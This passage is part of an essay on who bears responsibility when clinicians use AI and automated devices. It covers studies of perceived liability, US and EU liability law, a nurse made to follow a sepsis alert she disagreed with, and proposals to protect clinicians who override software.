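A nurse could be in the same position if a pump masked a patient's bleeding until it reached its dose limit. If the patient then died, the record would show that she had control at the time. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how often people are unfairly blamed.

One experiment suggests how the public assigns blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a hypothetical radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to find against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if no AI had been used. That may be fair when the AI is right, but a clinician who expects this reaction has a reason to follow the software even when she thinks it is wrong, as the surgical resident in the trauma study feared.

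The argument for clear clinical responsibility is that it protects patients. If the nurse, the manufacturer and the hospital can each blame another, nobody may check the dose. A nurse who is responsible for the dose has a reason to look at the patient as well as the display, and the family knows whom to ask. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license US doctors, similarly held in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for care when they use AI.

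This argument is strong only when the clinician has the information, time and power to prevent the harm. If an alarm sounds on the insulin pump with the leaking line and the nurse silences it without looking, she bears much of the responsibility. If the designers let the pump go far beyond the intended maximum before alerting her, they are mainly at fault. If the hospital had left her alone with two patients and she was helping the other one to breathe, the hospital should be held responsible. Naming one person in advance to respond to the alarm is compatible with all three judgements. Involving developers in investigations, as the York researchers propose, would make it easier to reach the right one.

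US liability law, however, can make the hospital and its staff more promising defendants than a device's maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Sedasys went through this process. A patient injured by a design flaw in such a machine may have little chance of suing the maker successfully. By contrast, the European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make it easier to prove a defect in a complex machine.

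### Nurses who disagree with the software

The power to override an alert does little for a nurse who expects to be punished for using it. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She thought the alert was wrong, because the patient's leukaemia could explain the blood results, but she drew the patient's blood anyway. Hospital rules required her to do so unless a doctor agreed to overrule the alert, and she could face discipline if she departed from the protocol and was wrong.

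A blood test is a small harm compared with untreated sepsis, so the hospital had a reason for its rule. But the software's output, formally only a warning, had in effect become an order to the nurse. Article 14 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it gives the power to override to the people the hospital assigns to oversee the system, and a hospital could assign the doctor rather than the nurse. It also doesn't specifically protect a nurse who disagrees from discipline.

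National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, wants employers to show that AI is safe before they use it and wants nurses to keep the right to act on their own judgement. In its 2024 survey of about 2,300 nurses, 60% didn't trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The survey isn't a reliable measure of opinion across the profession, because a union ran it and many respondents were its members, and the union also has an interest in protecting jobs. Neither point rebuts the complaint that nurses can be accountable for a patient without having the authority to reject AI advice about the patient's care.

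The Right to Override bill in the US Congress would protect health workers who overrule software. Without such a law, a nurse's protection depends on her contract, state employment law and hospital policy.

Such protection shouldn't make every override acceptable, because dismissing a correct warning can harm a patient as much as following a wrong one. A workable rule would protect overrides that clinicians make in good faith and can explain afterwards, while letting the hospital review what happened to the patient. It would also need to exclude overrides of some hard stops, such as a pump's block on a tenfold overdose.
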